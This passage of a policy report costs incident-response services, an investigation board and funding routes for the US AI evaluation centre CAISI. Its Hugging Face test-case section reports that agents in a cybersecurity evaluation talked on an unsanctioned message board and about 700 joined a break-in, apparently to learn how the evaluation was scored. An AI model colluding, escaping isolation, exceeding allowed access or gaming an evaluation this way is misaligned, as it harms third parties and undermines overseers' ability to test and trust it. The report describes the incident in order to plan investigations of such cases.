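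The White House's FY2027 proposal would close the division that handles most of CISA's relations with outside organisations and remove 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities. Congress may not agree to this, since the White House asked for a cut of about $490 million for FY2026 and the bill cut $268 million. Still, a plan that relies on those CISA staff to pass on AI warnings needs another way to reach the same organisations. Twenty liaison posts at an AI body would cost $6.8 million a year.

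A basic network for about 50 members could start with three analysts, two liaison officers and an engineer, at a cost of $2.1 million a year. A secure platform would add $1 million, bringing the total to $3.1 million. These figures are illustrative and assume that members pay for their own staff and equipment.

### The investigation board

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other forms of transport. For FY2027 it requested $145 million for 445 full-time equivalent staff, excluding a one-off sum to move its headquarters. That is about $326,000 per position, including laboratories, rent, travel and contracts. The total is 1.85 times what it pays in salaries, close to the 1.8 multiplier that CNAS and IFP use, so their rates look realistic for an organisation of full-time investigators.

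The cost of an investigation varies much more. The NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*. Dividing its whole budget by that number gives about $101,000 per report, but this average mixes small-aircraft accidents with airline disasters. For its part in international investigations, the board spent $302,871 in FY2025 on the Boeing 787 crash at Ahmedabad in India and about $5,000 on a case of severe turbulence. It also spent $155,153 that year on the *Titan* submersible, which was lost in 2023, so a large case can take money from several years' budgets. These sums cover the board's payroll, travel and other direct costs, but authorities in other countries led many of the investigations and paid for most of the work on them.

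The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident, which keeps its staff busy, but an AI board might have three serious cases one year and none the next. An AI board's staff would examine logs and model behaviour instead of wreckage, so the board would spend less on travel and hangars but would need computing and access to the developer's systems.

The NTSB's marine safety office is a better comparator for an AI board than the whole agency. It has 23 full-time-equivalent staff and costs $6.9 million a year, but it relies on the rest of the agency for laboratories, lawyers, computers and communications. The four offices that investigate accidents receive about half of the NTSB's budget, so a stand-alone AI board with investigators like the marine office's and the same share of support would cost about $14 million a year. A board inside a larger body could use that body's support staff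 and might need little more than $7 million.

Egan and colleagues base their proposal on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together up to 20 officials and company experts to study major cyber incidents. It began work in 2022 and finished only three investigations. Its best-known report, which criticised Microsoft's security after Chinese hackers broke into US government email accounts, came out almost a year after the break-in. Egan and colleagues blame the board's part-time membership, limited resources and dependence on companies' goodwill. When the board looked into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against telecommunications networks, companies became reluctant to share information and the board could not compel them to. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025.

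The new board would have full-time members and subpoena power. Twenty members at $342,000 each would cost $6.8 million, not counting investigators. The board could spend that money better on five members, the number the NTSB has, and 15 investigators. Subpoenas require lawyers, though perhaps not many. The NTSB's general counsel has a staff of ten, who also handle its ethics, contracts and public-records requests.

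Investigation boards often make enemies, which can threaten their funding. President Trump tried to defund the US Chemical Safety Board in his first term, but Congress kept funding it, including in FY2026, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*. An AI board that criticised powerful companies would need similar support in Congress.

### A test case: the Hugging Face break-in

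In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the non-profit METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

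METR published within two months of the break-in, far faster than the Cyber Safety Review Board had worked. Who paid matters to anyone using the case as a model. If METR's donors did, the public got the investigation for free, but donors have no duty to fund the next one. If OpenAI did, in cash or through free computing and staff time, the company under investigation helped fund its investigator. Either way, METR has no subpoena power, so it needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the agents' records, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

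A public team would have needed people to read those records, security specialists to trace the attack, computers to reproduce the agents' behaviour, and access to both companies' logs. The figures below are assumptions, including one hour to read each agent's record.

| Work | People | Weeks | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the records of 1,200 agents | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Reproducing the behaviour | 2 | 6 | 12 |
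| Tracing the attack on both companies' computers | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Legal work and liaison | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **11** | | **60** |

At CNAS's rate of about $7,800 per person-week, staff time for this investigation would cost $466,000, excluding computing. That is the same order of magnitude as the cost of the NTSB's largest international case in FY2025. If each record took four hours to read, the total would rise to 150 person-weeks and almost $1.2 million, unless the team read only a sample or used AI to pick out the important parts.

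But a government can't hire 11 specialists in the week after a break-in. Keeping them on staff costs $3.8 million a year. They could handle about eight investigations of this size a year, at $470,000 each. If there were only one, it would in effect cost the full $3.8 million, though the investigators could test models for the rest of the time.

### Reserve funds and surge contracts

A reserve fund is money set aside for an emergency, and a surge contract is an advance agreement for outside staff to help during one. Both can reduce the number of permanent posts, but permanent staff are still needed to take charge in the first hours.

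The NTSB has had a $2 million emergency fund for decades. Since 2000, it has drawn on the fund for only one accident, the crash of American Airlines flight 587 in New York in November 2001, at a final cost of $358,601. Congress topped up the fund in 2004, and it has held almost the full $2 million since. The law allows the fund to grow to $4 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Authorization of Appropriations*, a guide to the statute. The fund has stayed small because the NTSB's regular budget pays for its staff, laboratories and on-call investigators. A new AI body with the same fund would also need permanent investigators, or it would have no one ready to respond in an emergency.

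The much larger Disaster Relief Fund follows the same principle. The FY2026 bill gave it $26.4 billion, separate from the $5.7 billion for the agency that manages it. The fund pays for recovery across whole states, so its size is no guide to how much an AI body would need. But an AI body can copy the separation, which stops one large incident from using up the money for routine work.

Investigators would want to secure the logs on the first day of an incident, but without a reserve the body has to take money from other programmes or wait for Congress. Egan and colleagues use the CARES Act of March 2020 as an example of how fast Congress can act, and even that law took a little more than a week from the start of negotiations to the president's signature.

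A surge contract works best for skills the body rarely needs. Suppose it pays a company $500,000 a year to keep 20 cleared specialists available at short notice. If their work costs $15,500 a person-week, twice the rate for permanent staff, then calling up all of them for 12 weeks costs $3.7 million. In a year with one such emergency, the body spends $4.2 million, against $6.8 million for 20 permanent posts. With two emergencies it spends $8 million, more than the permanent posts would have cost.

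The calculation leaves out two problems. In a major incident, banks, utilities and AI companies will all want the same specialists, so the contract has to guarantee the government priority. Many of the best contractors also work for AI developers, and the body can't send them to investigate their own clients. It would have to check for conflicts of interest before it signs and keep contracts with more than one company.

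Computing needs a similar arrangement. FAS suggests that CAISI+ work with the pilot programme for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which could lend CAISI+ extra computers in a crisis.

### Adding incident response to an evaluation budget

The table adds a basic version of each service to the CNAS budget for CAISI, using the estimates above.

| Service | Posts | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting desk for 500 reports, with one in ten checked | 4 | $1.4 million |
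| One seat staffed at all hours | 5 | $1.7 million |
| Threat-sharing network for 50 members | 6 | $3.1 million |
| Standing investigation team | 11 | $3.8 million |
| Surge contract, before any call-up | – | $0.5 million |
| **Total** | **26** | **$10.4 million** |

This would raise the CNAS total from $59.2 million to $69.6 million a year, an increase of about 18 per cent. A one-off reserve of $4 million would cover one full call-up of the surge contract. The services cost much less than a separate organisation would because they rely on the centre's existing specialists to be on call.

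Checking half the reports instead of a tenth would add $3.1 million a year, and staffing three specialist seats instead of one would add $3.4 million. Replacing the investigation team with a stand-alone board would add about $10 million. With all three changes, incident response would cost about $27 million a year, half of it for the board. A government with less to spend could start with the duty seat, the reporting desk and the investigation team, at $6.9 million, and leave the network to industry until enough companies want to join.

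## Getting money from the public budget

Only a regular appropriation is likely to pay for a whole evaluation centre year after year. A department can get resources faster by moving money between programmes, selling tests to other agencies or borrowing staff, but these methods usually bring in less and may not last. At CNAS's prices, a centre with a basic incident-response service would cost about $70 million a year. CAISI began December 2026 under a stopgap law that kept its funding at the FY2026 level of up to $10 million a year. For FY2027, the president had requested $28 million and the House Appropriations Committee had proposed up to $15 million.

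### The president's request

A US agency starts asking for money more than a year before it can spend it. NIST drafts a request, the Commerce Department revises it, and the White House budget office fits it to the president's priorities before it goes to Congress. *NIST Budget Update*, by the agency's budget and policy directors (Gates and Szakal, 2026), shows that NIST was already preparing its FY2028 request in June 2026, while Congress was still working on FY2027.

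The long lead time is a handicap in a field that changes every few months. IFP notes that the administration prepared its FY2027 request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the models whose hacking ability caught agencies unprepared in spring 2026. IFP wants the administration to request about $84 million for FY2028. Even if the president agreed and Congress provided all of it on time, the money would not be available until October 2027.

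IFP puts the FY2027 request at $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion, while Gates and Szakal give a rise from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The $1 million difference, which would pay for about three posts, is entirely in the size of the increase. Rounding is unlikely to explain it, because the NIST slides give figures to the nearest $100,000. The $28 million figure is the better one to quote, since it is later and comes from the agency's own budget office. Analysts can check it in the separate exhibit for programme increases in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

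According to Gates and Szakal, the money would let CAISI lead US testing of commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, study advanced Chinese models and assess AI progress. It would also support the adoption of American AI abroad. The request is slightly more than the $26 million that IFP estimates a limited centre would cost, and a third of its estimate for an equipped one.

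An administration's budget request shows what it wants but is a poor forecast of what Congress will approve. For FY2026, the administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, and Congress refused, according to a bill summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee. For FY2027, the president wants to spend more on CAISI, but the House committee has offered little more than half of what he requested.

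### The House and Senate proposals

*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee's report on its bill, provides "up to $15,000,000 for CAISI" for research, standards and testing. This ceiling is 50 per cent above the FY2026 one, but the centre would gain much less than this suggests.

The extra $5 million would only replace the loan money that IFP counted in CAISI's FY2026 budget. The committee also wants NIST to use part of the $15 million for grants on AI chip security and ways to verify the chips' location, but it sets no amount for them. If NIST spent $5 million on the grants, CAISI would have $10 million for everything else, the same as its FY2026 appropriation.

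The committee would also require NIST to produce, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a voluntary security framework for AI systems in federal agencies and guidance on the security risks of open-source models. Neither task has its own funding. If each took five people half a year, the two would cost about $1.8 million at IFP's rate. If CAISI had to pay for both, that would be 12% of the $15 million.

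On 12 November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill, still marked as a draft in preparation for markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.1 billion for all the agencies the bill covers, against $77.3 billion in the House version. It lists artificial intelligence among the fields the committee wants NIST and other science agencies to support. The extra $3.7 billion gives the Senate more room, but it may not increase funding for a centre as small as CAISI. The statement's NIST passage is the first place to look for the Senate's CAISI figure, because the equivalent statement set the centre's ceiling for FY2026.

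Neither committee's figure is final, because the two chambers still have to agree on one bill and a joint explanatory statement. The House's $15 million is therefore best described as a committee proposal, even if it is later enacted.

### A rise inside a shrinking account

CAISI gets its money from Scientific and Technical Research and Services, an account it shares with NIST's laboratories. The president and the House committee both propose cutting the laboratories' funding while increasing CAISI's. The table uses figures from the House report and from Gates and Szakal, and treats the $11 million base as CAISI's FY2026 level.

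| Millions of dollars | FY2026 | President's request | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratory programmes | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| CAISI | 11.0 | 28.0 | Up to 15.0 |
| All other laboratory work (calculated) | 832.9 | 701.2 | At least 710.4 |
| Change in other laboratory work (calculated) | – | −131.7 (−16%) | Up to −122.5 (−15%) |

The House committee cut the laboratories' funding by $3.8 million more than the president had proposed, and left out $13 million of the increase he wanted for CAISI.

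The cut is easy to miss because the House bill's $1 billion for the whole account includes $274.6 million for community projects, which members of Congress choose and outside institutions carry out. House Appropriations Committee Democrats exclude these projects from their summary and put the cut to NIST research at $119 million.

CAISI's budget could therefore grow while AI expertise across NIST shrinks. The centre's work overlaps with the Information Technology Laboratory's, and both draw on the same account. If CAISI gained $17 million while the laboratory's AI teams lost $5 million, the government would have added only $12 million of capacity. NIST says it would protect AI and cybersecurity under the president's request, so most of the loss would probably fall on other fields. It did something similar in FY2026, when it protected its priorities and spread a $13 million reduction over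 its remaining work, according to slides it prepared in March (NIST, 2026).

Growing CAISI this way is politically awkward because its money comes from an account in which other programmes are shrinking, and those programmes have supporters in industry and Congress. Raising the laboratory total by as much as CAISI's budget grows would avoid this competition for funds, but it would require new money.

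### What the wording requires NIST to do

A sum in an appropriations act is legally binding. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), reserves "not less than $16,400,000" for enforcing anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties against China. If Congress passed that wording, the Commerce Department could not legally spend the money on anything else.

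CAISI's FY2026 ceiling and the House's FY2027 figure appear in the documents that accompany the bills. Those documents are not law unless the act gives them legal force, but agencies normally follow them because the same committees decide next year's budget. The House committee warns in its report that if agencies stop respecting its wishes, it may write detailed limits into the law and remove their freedom to move money.

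A dollar figure in a committee document can also determine which transfers need notice. Congress controls transfers between units it calls *programs, projects and activities*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers a different group of agencies, defines such a unit as any item with a dollar amount in the act or the accompanying reports. Under a definition like this, a centre with its own figure is a separate unit, so the agency can't move a large part of the centre's money elsewhere without giving notice.

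How much funding a budget figure protects depends on its wording. The House committee's instructions to NIST provide "not less than" the FY2026 level for quantum science, but "up to" $15 million for CAISI. If the laboratory account fell by 14 per cent, NIST could comply with both instructions by keeping quantum science at its FY2026 level and giving CAISI $9 million. A centre that plans to hire permanent staff would be better off with a minimum of $12 million in the act than with a maximum of $15 million in a report.

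### FY2027 in December 2026

FY2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a full-year appropriation for NIST. A continuing resolution funds the government until 11 December. Congress had only a handful of working days left to replace it, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap running until February or March. The administration has reportedly suggested 31 March as the end date.

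At up to $10 million a year, CAISI's share of the 72 days to 11 December is about $2 million. An extension to the end of March would bring it to about $5 million for half the year. The centre's budget for the other half would depend on what Congress did next:

| Outcome | Full year | October to March | April to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopgap for the whole year, as in FY2025 | Up to $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
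| House committee's figure | Up to $15 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| President's request | $28 million | $5 million | $23 million |

If CAISI got the president's figure, the money would arrive so late that it would have to spend more than four times as fast in the second half of the year as in the first. Because it could hardly hire that quickly, much of the money would go to contracts and computing, or wait until the following year if the act allowed that. Even after Congress acts, NIST has to wait for officials to review its spending plan.

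A full-year stopgap for FY2027 would help NIST's laboratories but hurt CAISI. It would normally keep the laboratories at the FY2026 rate of $843.9 million, well above either FY2027 proposal, but it would hold CAISI at its old level, and the centre would lose its best chance to grow. NIST's leaders could still regard the stopgap as a good result.

Congress can write exceptions, called *anomalies*, into a stopgap law. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a 12-page list of exceptions that the administration requested on 23 November. The list includes $5 billion for missile defence, $2 billion for NASA's return to the moon and $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious diseases. None of the requests described in the article is for CAISI. An exception is probably the fastest way to raise the centre's appropriation,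 since it could take effect in December. The request for disease monitoring shows that comparatively small programmes can get on the list.

If Congress passes no spending bill by 11 December, funding will lapse for the third time in 2026. During a lapse, agencies send home most staff whose work does not protect life or property. Testing could probably wait, but an incident-response team would need to settle in advance which duty officers could keep working and who would give them access to computers and contractors.

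### What the authorising bills would change

Congress has never set up CAISI in law, so a commerce secretary could reorganise or close it without a vote. An authorising act would make that harder and give supporters a funding figure to cite when they ask for an appropriation.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre by law and authorise $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this amount insufficient for the centre's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want the question to delay the bill.

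Over six years, the bill would authorise $120 million and the amendment would have authorised $600 million. The amounts differ so much because nobody had settled the cost. Obernolte told the committee it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". His $100 million a year is above both the CNAS and IFP estimates, which were intended to settle the cost. It is close to the middle of the $67 million to $155 million a year that FAS estimates for a centre with emergency duties.

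The $20 million authorisation could hurt the centre because it is $8 million below the president's request. Opponents of a larger appropriation could cite the lower figure, and House rules allow a member to object to spending above the authorised level, although the House often waives those rules. The centre's supporters therefore have good reason to seek a higher figure before the bill passes.

Representative Ted Lieu's draft *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) has a different weakness, because it authorises money for the centre only for FY2027, at $10 million, although the section establishing the centre would last six years after the bill became law. Congress could appropriate more later, but the act would not indicate how much. Other proposals should copy the bill's requirement that the director of NIST send Congress a yearly summary of the centre's budget, goals and measures of performance.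 The summary would show how much the centre plans to spend, which currently takes a search through ceilings, loans and slides to find out.

Authorising bills can also add costs. At the June meeting, the House Science Committee approved a bill requiring NIST to run a voluntary programme to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws. The programme resembles the reporting desk estimated earlier to cost $1.4 million to $4.4 million a year. Unless Congress appropriates money for it, NIST would have to pay for the programme from the same shrinking laboratory account.

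Any of these bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. The committee will probably have a new leader by then. After the November elections, FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) named the Democrat Zoe Lofgren as its expected head. Committee members from both parties voted for Obernolte's bill, so a new version has a reasonable chance of passing, but the sum may change.

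### Moving money within NIST

If Congress does not raise CAISI's budget, NIST can try to increase it from its own laboratory account. IFP puts that account at about $1.1 billion and describes roughly 70 per cent of it as flexible. In FY2026 the account contained $1,249 million, of which $405 million was for community projects. The remaining 68 per cent went to the laboratories, so IFP's flexible share may be the part that Congress did not assign to outside institutions. If so, it includes the salaries of current scientists, and NIST could not redirect most of it without ending their projects.

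The sums that CAISI needs are still small compared with the FY2026 laboratory budget. Raising the centre's funding from $10 million to the $26 million in IFP's limited version would take 1.9 per cent of that budget, and raising it to $84 million would take 8.8 per cent. Agency leaders make changes of the first size when their priorities shift, but the second would mean closing substantial programmes elsewhere.

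Congress limits how freely agencies can move money between programmes. Under the procedures in the House committee's FY2027 report, an agency must write to the House and Senate subcommittees at least 30 days before it adds more than $500,000 or 5 per cent, whichever is less, to an existing programme. For a centre with $10 million, both limits are $500,000, so NIST could add about one and a half posts without notice. It would also have to give notice before cutting another programme by 5 per cent.

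The "up to" wording is also a problem because the same procedures require notice of any increase, by any means, for an activity whose funds Congress has "denied or restricted". If the president asks for $28 million and Congress allows up to $15 million, the committees could reasonably regard $15 million as a restriction. NIST might be able to exceed that amount in a real emergency, particularly if it consulted the committees first. If it routinely reallocated money to get around a ceiling, it would risk the retaliation that the House committee describes.

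A well-supported transfer could reach CAISI within a couple of months, far sooner than a new appropriation. But it gives the centre little security, because the next director can reverse it and managers of the programmes that lost money will press to get it back.

### Using Commerce's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund

The Commerce Department also has a Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which IFP estimates at tens of millions of dollars in a typical year. IFP suggests using it for one-off investments, temporary extra capacity or a bridge until an appropriation arrives. The department's leaders decide how to use the fund, and they also have to consider the department's other needs.

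This money is best used for set-up costs. The two-rack cluster described earlier would cost $26 million to $28 million before special security, which could take most or all of the fund in a typical year. CAISI would therefore have a better chance if it asked for the computers and the building in separate years.

One-off money also creates permanent costs. Replacing the racks alone would use, on average, almost a third of CAISI's current ceiling each year. Before the department buys the machines, it should identify which appropriation will pay to keep them running. Using the fund to hire permanent staff would be riskier still, because their salaries would continue after the money ran out.

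### Selling tests to other agencies

The Economy Act lets one federal agency order work from another and pay what it costs. For instance, the Department of Homeland Security could pay CAISI to test whether new models help attackers break into power companies. The money comes from the ordering agency's existing appropriation, so Congress need not pass a new law, and the two agencies can begin once they agree on the work and the price.

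Some parts of the Commerce Department already rely heavily on reimbursement. *Department of Commerce* (2026), a chapter of the White House's budget appendix, shows that the department's central management account committed $165 million to reimbursable work in FY2025, compared with $94 million from its own appropriation. Much of the reimbursable work is probably shared services that the department's bureaus need every year, whereas demand for AI tests would be less steady.

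At the Model Testing Office's invented rates, a test takes 20 person-weeks and costs about $164,000 in staff time. Six paid tests would bring in $982,000, enough to fund 2.7 posts, but they would also take 2.7 posts' worth of work, so the Office would gain no capacity for its own programme. If it could not hire staff for the extra work, the paid tests would displace some of its own tests.

Customers also choose what they pay for. An agency worried about cyberattacks may buy cyber tests every year, but few agencies have a reason to pay for long-term research into hidden backdoors or for international standards. Customers' budgets can also shrink. CISA, one of the most likely customers, has lost almost a third of its workforce and faces another proposed cut. Reimbursable work is therefore best for specific tests that another agency needs, and CAISI's own appropriation should pay for the core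 team.

### Borrowing staff

CAISI can borrow staff from partner agencies that keep paying them, an arrangement called a non-reimbursable detail. It can also borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and eligible non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Either method could bring in a scarce specialist, such as a virologist who would not leave a university for a permanent federal job.

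An agency cannot always lend staff to another for free, because it may not use its appropriation to supplement another agency's without authority from Congress. In general, the work must also serve the lending agency's own purposes. An Energy Department physicist could therefore help CAISI test models for nuclear risks, but lending administrators for free to fill a budget gap would be hard to justify.

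Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act normally last up to two years and can be extended for two more. Staff on these assignments have time to design a set of tests but not to build a career at the centre. If someone joins for a year and spends three months getting clearances and learning the systems, the centre gets nine months of useful work.

Ten borrowed specialists and $1 million of paid tests would be worth about $4.5 million a year, just over a quarter of the $16 million gap between CAISI's current ceiling and IFP's limited version. IFP calls these methods piecemeal and says they would not be enough for even a limited centre. The methods are still useful in the months before an appropriation arrives, because specialists who already have clearances can start quickly.

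### What Britain's four-year settlement secures

UK AISI can plan its spending much further ahead than CAISI. When its financial year began in April 2026, UK AISI had a published plan of £60 million a year until March 2030. CAISI started its financial year six months later under a stopgap funding law that would expire in 72 days.

The plan lets the British institute sign multi-year contracts and offer permanent posts with more confidence. CAISI could make some of the same commitments, but it would have to allow for an FY2027 budget anywhere from $10 million to $28 million.

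Even so, the settlement is a plan made by ministers, and Parliament still approves departments' spending every year. Ministers can move money between years and programmes, and a new government can reopen the whole settlement in another spending review. In the plan's first year, the institute already got a new parent department and was promised an extra £120 million.

Annual budgets should in principle adapt faster to new risks, but the US centre's budget has stayed flat. Britain set its institute's funding in June 2025, before the jump in models' hacking ability, and took 16 months to announce more. Congress could have responded in each annual bill, yet CAISI's ceiling in December 2026 was the same $10 million that Congress first allowed for FY2024. CAISI also had no assurance that its funding would continue at that level.

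Congress can provide some of the British system's security without changing its annual process. In the Senate's draft bill, for example, $102 million of the $590 million for the International Trade Administration remains available until September 2028, a year longer than the rest. If CAISI's appropriation had the same wording, the centre could spend money that arrived in April 2027 over up to 18 months instead of six, giving it time to recruit properly. The wording would not guarantee new money in the second year, so salaries after September 2028 would still depend on another vote.

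## Money from foundations, industry fees and donated resources

Outside general taxation, a government can fund an AI body through a charitable foundation, a charge on the industry, or gifts of computing, model access and staff. Of these, only a compulsory charge could cover a core budget year after year, and New York has put a small one into law. Gifts suit fellowships, research grants and computing. All of these sources can give AI companies some influence over the body that tests them. The amount of influence depends on whether the companies can withdraw the money and what they get in return.

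### The proposed NIST Foundation

Congress has created non-profit foundations that raise private money for the work of several US science agencies. The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create one for NIST, called the Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024), a summary of the bill's first version, lists the foundations of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agriculture and energy departments as models.

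The 2024 version of the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Members of both chambers reintroduced it on 1 April 2025, and AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025) lists four Republican and three Democratic cosponsors in the House. The Senate sent its version to the commerce committee the same day, according to Congress Docket's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025). The bill had gone no further by June 2026, and it will lapse again if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. A budget for FY2027 should therefore assume no money from the foundation.

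IFP expects a NIST Foundation to pay for things that a government agency does badly, such as large fellowship programmes and ambitious partnerships with companies. CAISI's core work would still need appropriations. At IFP's full-cost figure of about $350,000 per person, a 20-person fellowship would cost $7 million a year, though fellows may cost less than permanent staff. Fellows leave when donors stop giving, so a body that relied on them to run its regular tests could no longer run those tests.

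FAS gives the foundation a larger role. It treats private money as a possible fallback if Congress provides too little for CAISI+, and suggests partnerships with technology companies could offset some costs. Such funding is a weak basis for a budget of at least $67 million a year, because most of it pays for permanent staff and secure computing.

The bill is worded broadly enough to let donors pay for work close to the centre's core. According to The Lobby News' *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025), the foundation could support the development of benchmarks across NIST's fields. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and AI companies compete on their scores. A developer that paid for a benchmark could learn early what it measures, or steer the money towards testing abilities in which its models do well.

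Charitable donors also have their own aims. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics argued that the fellows would favour the funder's concern with catastrophic risk. Some in Washington saw the placements as a way to buy influence, even though the funder did not sell AI models. A NIST fellowship would probably face the same complaint unless someone other than the donor chose the fellows and their assignments.

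### What happened at the health foundations

The NIH and CDC foundations have each raised more than $1 billion since they began in the mid-1990s. That is a very small supplement to the NIH's budget, which is now more than $45 billion a year. A NIST foundation that raised money in the same proportion to its agency's budget would bring in a few million dollars a year for all of NIST's fields. AI companies could give far more than that, but they have a direct interest in what CAISI finds. The worst dispute at the NIH foundation involved donors with a similar interest in the results.

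In 2018 the NIH stopped a $100 million trial of whether a daily alcoholic drink protects the heart. Five large drinks companies had pledged $67.7 million towards it through the foundation. An internal inquiry found that NIH staff had sought the industry's support before the agency formally planned the trial, had hidden some of these contacts from colleagues, and seemed to have framed the science in a way that favoured finding a benefit from drinking.

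The companies had made their pledges to the foundation, which was supposed to keep them at a distance from the scientists. That separation failed because the damage came from conversations held before any gift. A NIST foundation would need rules on what agency staff may discuss with potential donors, as well as on the money it receives.

The National Football League pledged $30 million to the NIH foundation in 2012 for medical research, with brain injuries as a priority. When the NIH chose a Boston University team for a $16 million study of brain disease in former players, the league objected to the lead researcher. Democrats on a House committee concluded in 2016 that the league had tried improperly to influence the choice. The NIH paid for the study with its own money.

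The NIH could do that because $16 million is a tiny part of its budget. That sum is more than CAISI's whole appropriation, so CAISI could not replace a gift of that size if a developer withdrew it after an embarrassing test result.

The dispute at the CDC was over what donors chose to support. *The BMJ* reported in 2015 that companies had given more than $26 million through the CDC Foundation to a coalition that promoted wider testing and treatment for viral hepatitis. Several of the companies sold hepatitis C tests or drugs. More testing may well have been good for patients, but the gifts could matter without anyone falsifying a result, because they drew attention to one disease out of the many the CDC deals with.

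### The Alignment Project

In Britain, the AI Security Institute already pools public, philanthropic and company money in its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It offered grants of up to £1 million, along with up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors could also put money into companies working on this problem.

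By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. Splitting the whole £27 million among them would have given an average of £450,000, but the government kept some money for a second round that summer.

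The other backers listed by the UK AI Security Institute include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, two British research funders, Microsoft, Anthropic, and charities such as Schmidt Sciences. Neither press release gives a full breakdown by donor, so readers can work out OpenAI's share but not the combined share of all the AI companies, which matters more for judging the fund's independence.

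This arrangement is safer than having companies pay for the institute's tests. OpenAI's money goes to university scientists and others outside government, so the institute could lose it and still test OpenAI's next model. Company ties could still influence which research gets funded. An expert board advises on the fund's direction, and one of its members, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. The government's list of members mentions only his post at Carnegie Mellon University. The connection doesn't mean he favoured anyone, but a fund with company donors should publish its advisers' links to those companies and say when they have to stand aside.

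Pooled funds also take up staff time. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that the institute should avoid overstretching its technical staff, and give becoming a research funder as an example of work it should leave to others. If three of its technical staff worked full-time on grants, that would be up to 3 per cent of the technical workforce, a modest share for £27 million of research. The share would rise if the fund grew and the institute's staff did not.

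### How industry fees work

A company pays a fee for a service it requests, such as the review of a licence application. A levy applies to every company in a category, whether or not it uses a service. A US agency usually needs a specific law for either, because it must send the money to the Treasury unless Congress lets the agency keep it. Three American systems show the main designs.

| System | Who pays | Typical charge | Taxpayers' share |
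|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review | Applicants and makers of approved drugs | About $4.7 million for an application with clinical data and $440,000 a year for each approved product (FY2026) | Roughly a third of spending on human drugs |
| Nuclear regulation | Applicants and licence holders | A little over $300 an hour at the standard rate; about $5 million a year for a power reactor | Activities that Congress excludes from fees |
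| Foreign-investment review | Companies that file a formal notice of a deal | Up to $300,000, depending on the deal's value | Estimated at nothing for FY2027 |

The last system funds the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that checks whether foreign purchases of American companies threaten national security. The House Appropriations Committee's draft bill for FY2027, *Making appropriations for financial services and general government* (2026), would appropriate $22 million for CFIUS and reduce that sum as filing fees come in, leaving an estimated $0 to be paid from general taxation. If the fees came to only $15 million, taxpayers would cover the other $7 million. CFIUS can therefore plan its work without knowing how many deals companies will file.

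Two other CFIUS provisions would suit an AI levy. The money stays available until CFIUS spends it, so a late appropriation does not force a rush to spend at the end of the year. The chair can transfer money to any agency on the committee after notifying Congress. A shared AI fund could likewise pay the homeland security and energy departments for their help with weapons-related tests.

Fees don't make CFIUS independent of Congress, which still sets the $22 million each year. Nor do they increase its funding, because each dollar in fees replaces a dollar of tax. Under the drug-fee law, by contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can collect fees only if Congress keeps appropriations above a minimum, so that industry money adds to public money. An AI levy without such a minimum could leave CAISI with the same $10 million as before while making it answerable to different people.

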